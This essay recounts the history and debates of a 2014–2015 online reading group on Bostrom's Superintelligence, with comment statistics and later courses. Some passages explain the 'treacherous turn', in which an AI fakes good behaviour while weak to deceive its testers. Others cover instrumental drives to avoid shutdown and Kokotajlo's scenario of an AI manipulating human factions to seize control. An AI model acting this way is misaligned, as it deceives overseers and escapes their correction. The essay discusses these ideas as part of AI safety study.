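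One of Grace's research questions for the week was which combinations of intelligence and goals are plausible in practice. Later critics have taken up this question. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises a defence of the thesis for refuting only the claim that all human-designed superintelligences would share a small set of goals. Someone could reject that claim and still think that intelligence makes some goals much more likely than others. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung explains that an opponent of the thesis must hold that moral reasoning and knowledge constrain a system's final goals. Some philosophers point to people's ability to reconsider their goals, but people who do so already care about being reasonable or good, and a machine might not.

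### Hidden goals and "tool" AI

In weeks 10 to 16, the group discussed what an AI with the wrong goals would do and how its makers might prevent it. Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means, such as staying alive and gaining resources. A machine built to make paperclips and one built to cure diseases would both fail if someone switched them off, so both have a reason to prevent that.

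Week 11's "treacherous turn" follows from this. An AI with bad goals does better by behaving well while it is weak, but no longer needs to once nobody can stop it. Its good behaviour in tests is therefore poor evidence of good goals, and becomes weaker evidence as the AI gets better at recognising what its testers hope to see.

An AI might go wrong without any deceit, by following its instructions literally in a way nobody intended. Bostrom's example is a machine that is supposed to make people smile and does so by paralysing their faces. Week 13 covered ways to limit what an AI can do, and week 14 covered ways to shape its goals.

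Another suggestion was to avoid building an agent. A "tool" AI would work like a map program, which proposes a route but doesn't drive the car. Bostrom doubted that very powerful software of this kind would remain safe. A program that searches widely for solutions might return one with consequences its users hadn't foreseen, or might manage its own search so cleverly that it began to act like an agent.

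A week 9 commenter had made a good case for tools by questioning Bostrom's assumption that an AI must have preferences about the state of the whole universe. A program could take a description of a limited problem and return a good action without having preferences about anything outside that problem. Researchers already knew how to do this in principle, given enough computing power, but they didn't know how to specify a goal for the universe without relying on a particular model of it. The commenter admitted that such a program would still be dangerous, because somebody could ask it to optimise the universe.

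AI companies have gone beyond tools. The research that Claude "leads" at Anthropic is much closer to an agent's work than to what a map program does.

### Wages, population and power among many AIs

Most of the book's argument until then concerned a singleton, a single agent or body with ultimate power. In weeks 17 to 19, the group turned to the multipolar scenario, in which many agents share power. Bostrom gave this scenario little space, but Grace cautioned in *Superintelligence 17* that this probably didn't reflect a consensus that a singleton was more likely or more important. She named Robin Hanson as perhaps the loudest defender of the opposite view.

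In his economic forecast, Bostrom assumed that cheap substitutes for human workers would arrive quickly, in a world with little regulation and strong property rights. Employers would then have no reason to pay a person more than a machine costs for the same job, so wages would fall to about the price of the substitutes, perhaps below what a person needs to live. Total income would be very large, but all of it would go to owners of capital, including the AIs themselves. Everyone else would depend on charity or redistribution.

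Machines have mostly raised wages so far, because they made workers more productive. Bostrom's counterexample was the horse, which also benefited from new equipment until engines replaced it. One reader found this a good answer to economists who expect machines to keep raising wages indefinitely.

For the opposing view, Grace cited the economist Tyler Cowen, who thought smart machines would always complement human labour, though the workers they complemented would change. People who worked well with machines would become very rich and would pay others to be, in effect, personal servants. A doctor might become more of a therapist and motivational coach. Cowen relied on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. But the principle doesn't guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough for food and rent. Grace thought the two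 views might be closer than they seemed, and found it hard to imagine people earning more than a machine costs to run once machines could do everything.

Evidence on substitution has changed quickly. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects in *Remote Labor Index*, and the best agent's work was at least as good as a professional's on 2.5% of them. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. The index measures whether machines can do the jobs, but not the effect on pay.

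Grace proposed that people make up for lost wages by investing ahead of time in the capital that would become profitable. She quoted a proposal for governments to buy every citizen a portfolio of shares at 18, with restrictions on cashing it in. She was less worried that people without jobs would be miserable, since college students and people living in luxury seem to do all right. She guessed that the unemployed suffer more from losing respect and purpose than from having nothing to do.

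Population was a harder problem. Bostrom argued that if each new person or digital mind receives a share of a common pool, the types that reproduce most will multiply until resources run short. This could happen fast, since software can copy itself in moments. Parents could prevent this shortage by paying for their own offspring. One commenter hoped that people could escape scarcity by spreading through space faster than their numbers grew. Another replied that the volume they could reach grows at most with the cube of time, while population can grow exponentially. Between the 1,000th and 2,000th years of an expansion, the volume would grow eightfold, but a population that doubled every century would grow about a thousandfold.

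The thread also covered a conflict between common moral beliefs. Many people think that everyone should have a vote, that almost everyone may have children and that nobody should be able to buy an election. Under the first two beliefs, a rich digital mind could pay for a million copies of itself, each with a vote, which would violate the third. Someone predicted that people would resolve the conflict by refusing to treat digital minds as persons. That would protect elections, but it would settle the moral status of those minds for a reason unrelated to what they are like.

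Bostrom did not expect a multipolar world to be permanent. Week 19 covered how a singleton might form later, through a second transition from brain emulations to more advanced AI, through large groups of copied minds with a common purpose, or by treaty. In week 17, a commenter had suggested that a world of emulations might not stay multipolar for long, because AI research would continue. Another commenter thought constant redistribution might leave nobody with enough spare capital to pay for that research.

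Outside the reading group, Grace used *Event* (2015) to announce a workshop with Hanson on research projects about multipolar scenarios, held a week after the week 19 post. AI Impacts grouped the resulting ideas by whether they concerned how a multipolar world might arise, what would happen in it or how to make it safe.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Weeks 20 to 22 covered how to get values into a machine, either by having it learn them or by arranging several agents to check one another. Week 23 was about which values to choose. It drew 98 comments on LessWrong, more than any week since the fifth.

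The proposal under discussion was coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, which Yudkowsky (2004) had set out in a paper of that name. He warned readers that he planned to have an unexpected insight that would make it obsolete in late June, then added that it had taken two days. A later summary by Yudkowsky, in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, defines CEV as roughly what existing people would want an AI to do if they

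- knew everything the AI knew,
- could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments, and
- knew themselves perfectly and had better self-control or could change themselves more easily.

The AI acts on these wishes only to the extent that most people's wishes would predictably agree. Unlike a vote, CEV would try to discount the factual mistakes behind what people want. It also allows for moral progress, whereas an AI that enforced the values of 2015 would preserve any errors people were making then.

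One objection to CEV is that people's wishes might never agree, however much they learned. The AI would act only where those wishes agree, which could leave it with little to do. A commenter in week 9 had complained that Yudkowsky's definition relied on a hope of agreement that nobody could guarantee. Defenders could reply that nobody knows how far informed people would agree. That uncertainty is a reason to find out before building the AI, and perhaps to doubt that anyone could check its answer.

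In the thread for *Superintelligence 24* (2015), skeptical_lurker described how agreement might fail. Suppose each religious group scores every person who shares its faith +1 and everyone else −1. With three groups of equal size, every person gets +1 from one group and −1 from the other two, so the total is negative whatever resources the AI has. The AI could raise the total only by changing people's beliefs or reducing the number of people. The commenter doubted that people hold their religions that strongly, and thought extrapolation might reveal that believers really wanted happiness and a community. Another possible fix was to count only what people want for themselves, though that would also discard a parent's wish for a child to be well.

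Participants also disagreed about whose wishes to include. One argued that a rational person would include only the smallest group that contained them. Yudkowsky favored including everyone, partly because rival groups have less reason to fight over who builds an AI that will serve them all. RomeoStevens asked whether to include only living humans, or also animals with enhanced minds or future minds that people would value. When skeptical_lurker proposed taking an average, RomeoStevens replied that somebody would still have to choose the weights.

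CEV might also faithfully carry out bad values. RomeoStevens thought that if humanity's true wishes involved unacceptable suffering, an AI should do what is morally right instead. Bostrom discussed this alternative in the week 24 reading. It doesn't require people to agree, but it requires moral facts to exist, and Grace asked whether such facts would matter if nobody cared about them. The commenter lump1 thought they would, but worried about how a machine could find them. People reject moral theories that have repugnant conclusions, and their sense of what is repugnant comes from evolution. An AI without that history might have no basis for judging moral theories, and one that received human intuitions from its programmers might later dismiss them as arbitrary.

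Bostrom also considered a compromise in which an AI would devote the universe to moral goodness but leave humanity its own galaxy. According to diegocaleiro, the mathematician Olle Häggström thought it would be monstrous for humanity to keep even one galaxy, a view diegocaleiro found inhuman. The compromise appealed to skeptical_lurker because it didn't depend entirely on one moral theory, but some theories would conflict even if each had its own galaxy. Someone who cared only about reducing suffering would object to a galaxy whose inhabitants valued noble struggle, however far away it was.

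A simpler approach would be to tell the AI to do what its makers mean. Grace asked whether this differed much from telling it to do what they want. If it doesn't, the makers still have to decide whether what they want is good, which CEV was meant to spare them.

### What to do before the answers arrive

The last readings moved from the design of a machine to the choices people could make beforehand, including which technologies to develop first and whether rival projects should cooperate. In his final chapter, Bostrom argued that a discovery makes information available earlier than it would otherwise have been. He thought the timing hardly matters for many questions in mathematics and philosophy, which later people or machines will be better equipped to answer. He quoted a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, a top mathematics prize, shows that the winner was capable of something important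 and didn't do it. He advised people to work on AI safety first because it has a deadline.

A reader of *Superintelligence 29* disagreed with Bostrom about philosophy, arguing that the hardest problems in the book were about what "value" means. An ideal planner, in this reader's view, would therefore slow down all of science until philosophy caught up. The objection fits Bostrom's principle better than his examples do, because a philosophical question also has a deadline if someone must answer it to build a safe AI.

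Bostrom recommended work that is good under many assumptions and moral views, and in which extra effort makes a large difference. He thought strategic analysis qualified, especially the search for crucial considerations, which are ideas that could reverse a judgment about what helps. He also thought building capacity qualified, for instance by assembling well-informed donors who could respond when such ideas appeared. One commenter wondered how to look for ideas that overturn one's firmest beliefs without having to take every crackpot seriously, but nobody offered a method.

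The preference for robust work drew the sharpest criticism. Suppose one project does 10 units of good on either of two equally plausible views of the future. Another does 40 units of good on the first view and 10 units of harm on the second, for an average of 15. Bostrom's advice seems to favour the first project despite its lower average. A commenter called this ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unclear odds that is usually a mistake.

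The same commenter partly defended Bostrom by suggesting that people may overestimate the benefits of their projects and underestimate the harms. If the second project would really do 30 units of harm on the second view, its average falls to 5, below that of the safer project. The commenter found such a bias plausible but noted that Bostrom hadn't argued for it. Without that argument, robustness is at best a rule of thumb for people who distrust their own estimates, which probably described most people in a field with as little feedback as AI risk had in 2015.

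Under "Another view", Grace quoted the sceptic Andrew Ng, who worried more about jobs than about AI "turning evil". He compared trying to prevent evil AI to fighting overpopulation on Mars, which might be a serious problem in hundreds of years but which nobody could work on productively now. He said human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and gave the example of translation programs, which had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world and still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it.

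Ng added that enough thoughtful researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, had criticised the hype about "superintelligence" to settle the argument. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has since moved far from that position. In October 2026 he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urged safety-minded staff to quit the leading labs. This change undermines Ng's appeal to expert opinion, but it doesn't answer his Mars comparison, which was about whether researchers could do useful technical work in 2015.

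One commenter found Ng's position on technical work somewhat reasonable but thought the analogy was flawed, because overpopulation on Mars would be easy to notice and the moment when safety work becomes possible might not be. That moment might also come after the last chance to prevent a disaster. The commenter suggested that sceptical researchers name a trigger in advance, such as a test that an AI must pass or a date in expert forecasts, after which they would agree the work was worth doing.

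Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research is a trigger of this general kind. The difficulty remains even with a named threshold, since METR's estimates of the company's pace fell on both sides of it.

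## Who took part and what followed

Fairly few people took part in these debates, and the number of comments fell as the months passed. LessWrong lists 1,753 comments on the 29 weekly posts. The first post received 233, the first five received 734 in total, and the last five received 102 in total.

### Comments and votes

LessWrong also shows each post's points, which are roughly the votes for it minus the votes against. Points fell much less than comments did.

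| Weeks | Comments | Comments per post | Points per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 734 | 147 | 23 |
| 6–10 | 337 | 67 | 16 |
| 11–15 | 207 | 41 | 13 |
| 16–20 | 184 | 37 | 10 |
| 21–24 | 189 | 47 | 13 |
| 25–29 | 102 | 20 | 13 |

The first post got an unusual 43 points, so this comparison starts with week 2. Between weeks 2–5 and weeks 25–29, comments per post fell by 84% and points per post by 23%. Voting takes much less effort than commenting, so many people probably kept reading after they stopped commenting. This is weak evidence, because people can vote without reading and some votes may have come years later.

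Comment counts are also a poor guide to the number of people taking part. In the week 1 thread of *Superintelligence reading group*, 45 named accounts commented. Grace wrote about 40 of the 233 comments, many of them discussion questions, and NxGenSentience and cameroncowan together wrote nearly 40 more. These three accounts wrote about a third of the thread, so a discussion could lose dozens of comments when one or two frequent commenters left.

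KatjaGrace's week 7 post drew 60 comments from 16 named accounts, half of which had not commented in week 1. One of the new accounts belonged to Daniel Kokotajlo, who replied years later, but several of the others joined while the series was running, so the group was gaining some people as it lost others.

The number of comments also depended on the subject. Week 22, on emulations and institutions, drew only 11 comments, while the next week's post, on coherent extrapolated volition, drew 98. Evidently, plenty of people were still willing to comment in February if a topic interested them. Christmas made no obvious difference, since the posts of 22 and 29 December each drew slightly more comments than the one before.

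Other explanations are harder to check. Some readers may have fallen behind in the book. The first thread collected general remarks about the book and the format that nobody needed to repeat. LessWrong may also have become quieter over the same months, which would show up in the comment counts of unrelated posts. Comment counts also exclude people who read only the email alerts, and no subscriber count has been found.

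### Newcomers and specialists

MIRI looked for readers beyond LessWrong's regular users. Muehlhauser (2014) invited the institute's supporters to join in *MIRI's September Newsletter*. The Kurzweil Library published a notice, *Superintelligence reading group*, which reached people interested in future technology.

Participants varied widely in how much they knew about AI. One reader in week 1 wanted to learn more about backpropagation and reinforcement learning, two basic methods for training AI systems. PhilGoetz had a doctorate in AI and had taught a university course on it. Someone who joined *Superintelligence 8* late had followed the field from outside for thirty years. A participant in the last week was an artist who had spent most of the previous three years trying to get people talking about AI risk.

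Some participants already worked on AI risk, including Muehlhauser, who posted as lukeprog, Paul Christiano and Kaj Sotala. They commented in the same threads as everyone else. In week 1, AshokGoel commented that AI was good only at games without chance or hidden information. Christiano said that programs could already win at poker and bridge, and asked for an example of a game with hidden information at which people were still far ahead. Sotala mentioned a student team that had worked for a few months on a program that beat a strong European player of the strategy game StarCraft. He suggested that commercial games had weak computer opponents because players want to enjoy defeating them.

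Another commenter, lackofcheese, thought the StarCraft win was probably a one-off, because the best programs lost every game to the human representative in organised matches. ScottMessick recommended Arimaa, a board game designed to be intuitive for people and difficult for computers, and wrote that computers were nowhere close to beating the top players. In April 2015, within weeks of the group's last post, a reader returned to the thread to report that a computer had beaten them.

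Specialists also corrected mistakes. NxGenSentience feared that quantum computers would end encryption altogether. A commenter called asr replied that known quantum methods would break some widely used systems but not all, and that researchers had candidate replacements. NxGenSentience was "a tiny bit relieved" and turned to the narrower problem of how to protect documents already encrypted with the vulnerable systems.

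Bostrom's book opens with an unfinished fable about sparrows who go looking for an owl to raise as a helper before they know how to tame one. The commenter gallabytes thought the fable would introduce AI risk to someone who had never read about it, and tested this by asking a number of acquaintances to read it. Most thought it was about the futility of bending nature to human wishes, even though they knew the book's title. The test was small and informal, but it gave the group a reason to doubt that an example its members found clear would persuade outsiders.

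The fable also started an argument about method. John_Maxwell thought the sparrows would learn more by experimenting on young owls than by theorising without any. Muehlhauser answered that people research quantum computing without quantum computers, and that NASA analyses a Mars rover at length even though it can't test the rover on Mars. Both examples show that early work can be useful, but they involve physics that researchers already understand fairly well, so they are weaker support for early work on a machine whose design nobody knows.

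### The survey and the closing feedback

The group also had a questionnaire, *Superintelligence reading group survey*, in which participants could say whether they were keeping up with the reading, rate how useful they found the group from 0 to 5, and say whether they usually, occasionally or never joined the discussion. They could also choose their favourite parts of the posts and suggest changes.

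The form has no date, but it lists "Another view", so Grace probably circulated it after she added that part to the posts. The answers would help explain the fall in comments by distinguishing silent readers from people who had fallen behind, but no results have been found.

Grace responded to requests in the threads. She told European readers that no time would fall outside everyone's working hours, and suggested that they agree on their own starting time and meet then. The first thread has no record of them doing so.

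Only a few people answered when Grace asked in *Superintelligence 29* what they had thought of the group. One said they had "nothing of value to add to the discussion" but had found the summaries and opposing views useful. Another planned to return to the posts to reread parts and follow the links. A third enjoyed the idea of the group but thought the book had little to do with intelligence and that most books in the field repeated each other. All of them had stayed to the end, so their views may not represent those of people who left. The first response shows that someone could follow the series and benefit from it while adding almost nothing to the comment counts.

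After 29 weeks, the group had detailed notes on the case for caring about AI risk but no short summary for newcomers. Someone else in the last thread wanted a good one. One reader was surprised that none seemed to exist, and another offered an essay on caring about the long term but wasn't sure it was good or short.

### What became of the research questions

Readers had no obvious place to put answers to the research questions. In week 1, a reader called Liso proposed a wiki where participants could improve weak parts of the book together. TRIZ-Ingenieur supported the idea and hoped to send Bostrom organised comments for the next edition. Grace replied that MIRI would not run anything like that soon, but that readers were welcome to start a wiki or share a document on a particular question.

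The questions were also large. One in *Superintelligence 5* was how much faster AI would progress if many more researchers joined the field, which economists could spend years studying. In another thread, Grace wondered whether the questions should take an afternoon rather than a PhD, and a reader asked for at least one that would take an afternoon. Grace's own look at renewable energy funding was closer to that size.

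AI Impacts was better suited to this research. Grace was involved in both the reading group and AI Impacts, and both drew on Muehlhauser's list of questions. Her last post also linked to her own list of research projects and to other people's. These connections don't show that AI Impacts used work by the group's members.

AI Impacts later ran surveys on expert forecasts, the subject of week 2. In 2023, it surveyed 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer than 69 years apart.

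This gap supports Grace's warning in week 1 that forecasts of "human-level AI" depend heavily on what the phrase means. She had also raised the question of cost, which the survey resolved by defining the machines as cheaper than people. But Bostrom's book already covered surveys of this kind, so the shared subject isn't evidence that the reading group led to later ones.

AI Impacts also studied discontinuous progress, or sudden jumps in a technology's performance. It found ten events in history, including the development of nuclear weapons, that each advanced some measure by more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate. The finding bears on the week 7 dispute over how likely a sudden jump in AI was. It shows that such jumps are possible, but because the search was for striking cases, it doesn't show how common they are among all technologies. Again, the connection with the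 group is the shared subject.

In 2022, Grace returned to the whole argument in an essay on counterarguments to the basic case for existential risk from AI. She first reduced the case to three steps: superhuman AI systems would probably pursue goals, those goals would probably be bad for people, and the future would then probably be bad. The last thread had lacked a short summary like this. She then looked for gaps in each step.

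Two of her objections resemble points she had raised in the reading group. One is that accumulated knowledge may explain more of human power than individual intelligence does. When Grace asked about this in week 1, gallabytes strongly favored accumulated knowledge, arguing that if Newton had been born in ancient Egypt, he would almost certainly not have discovered calculus. In the 2022 essay, Grace used the same point to question whether a very intelligent machine would be correspondingly powerful.

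The other resemblance concerns companies. In week 5, Grace described them as collective intelligences that respond slowly. A shop can plan for theft better than any one person could, but when somebody steals chewing gum, it can only rely on an employee and procedures worked out months before. In 2022, she argued that the case for AI risk might prove too much, because it would also apply to corporations, which have superhuman abilities and goals that differ from people's but haven't destroyed the world. So some of Grace's doubts lasted, but the resemblance doesn't show that the discussion produced them, since she had raised these points herself.

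### Later uses of the threads

Kokotajlo's reply about the Spanish conquests came roughly five years after the rest of the week 7 thread and is the highest-scoring comment there. In response to the point that the Spanish had help from local rebels, he argued that an AI would have such help too. He suggested that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, in which the AI advises one side and somehow ends up in charge.

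On this reading, the conquests are a better model of an AI that wins by manipulating people, though the objection about disease remains.

In a 2020 essay, Kokotajlo developed the comparison and added the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured ports around the Indian Ocean. The comment shows that Kokotajlo had read the old thread, but it doesn't mention the essay, so it's unclear from the comment whether the thread gave him the idea or he already had it when he went back to the thread.

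In ten years, three posts and a 2021 comment by other writers linked to Grace's week 5 post. The posts were about three kinds of competitiveness (2020), "wide" and "tall" superintelligence (2023), and a compute overhang (2024), which is a surplus of computing power that a new kind of AI could use at once. Judging by their titles, the 2023 and 2024 posts dealt with the week 5 question of whether more minds, faster minds or better minds matter most. These links are few for a forum that publishes constantly, but Grace's notes remained a useful reference for a few writers.

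### Reading groups and courses since

In 2017, a group in Stockholm met in person to discuss Bostrom's book. *Meetup : Superintelligence chapter 4* announced a presentation and discussion, with later chapters to follow every two weeks. Grace's group had moved at about the same pace, and neither group required people to have read the book, but these similarities are too common to show that the Stockholm organisers were copying her. *Superintelligence chapter 6* announced a meeting on 26 May at KTH, a technical university. The evening meetings suited Europeans much better than Grace's schedule, and the group often went out to dinner afterwards.

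Later courses relied more on small groups and on people who had agreed to attend. AGI Safety Fundamentals, which began in 2021, gave participants a shared reading list and put them in groups with a facilitator. One participant became more confident about questioning people who knew more, but wanted stronger accountability and more arguments against the usual case for AI risk. Grace had included such arguments in many of her posts. Accountability was harder for her because a forum host can't tell silent readers from people who have left, while a facilitator can see who missed a call.

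A 2023 reading group called "Key Phenomena in AI Risk" also selected its members. Applicants sent a CV and explained why they wanted to join. Members read for at least two hours and joined a 90-minute call each week for seven weeks. The organisers planned two to six groups of four to eight people, including a facilitator, so at most 48 people could take part. Grace's first thread alone had 45 named accounts, and she had turned nobody away. Selection let the later group expect more from each member, but it excluded the casual readers whom MIRI had welcomed in 2014.

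Grace wrote her summaries for everyone. *MATS AI Safety Strategy Curriculum v2* (Filan and Kidd, 2024) describes a discussion series run by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. It explains that organisers summarised some weeks' readings for the facilitators, to help them lead discussions among people who were expected to do the reading themselves. Filan had commented in Grace's week 7 thread under the name DanielFilan, which links him to both series but is not evidence that one shaped the other.

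Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List* came from a four-week group for members of a fellowship in 2026. Each week had up to eight hours of core reading, with the most important items marked for anyone who had only an hour. In some exercises, participants entered their own assumptions into a model of AI progress and shared the resulting takeoff forecast, or estimated the probability that AIs would scheme against their developers. Grace usually asked for opinions rather than numbers. Numbers are easier to compare between people and to check later, but they can make a guess look more precise than it is.

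MIRI took a different approach with its next major book. In 2025, *yams's shortform* offered the institute's help to groups reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Leaders of existing groups could apply, and MIRI might provide study questions, a facilitator or copies of the book. The institute had run a single discussion itself in 2014. Supporting groups run by other people would spread the work but leave no single public record like the LessWrong threads.

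People who doubt the claims made for AI have formed reading groups too. The AI Skeptics Reading Group's *Disabling Intelligences, reflections* (2026) went out by email an hour before a video call with Rua Williams, whose book members had been reading week by week. The organiser's notes gave people a starting point, much as Grace's had. Members could raise their objections with Williams that evening, whereas TRIZ-Ingenieur had hoped to reach Bostrom in time for a second edition.
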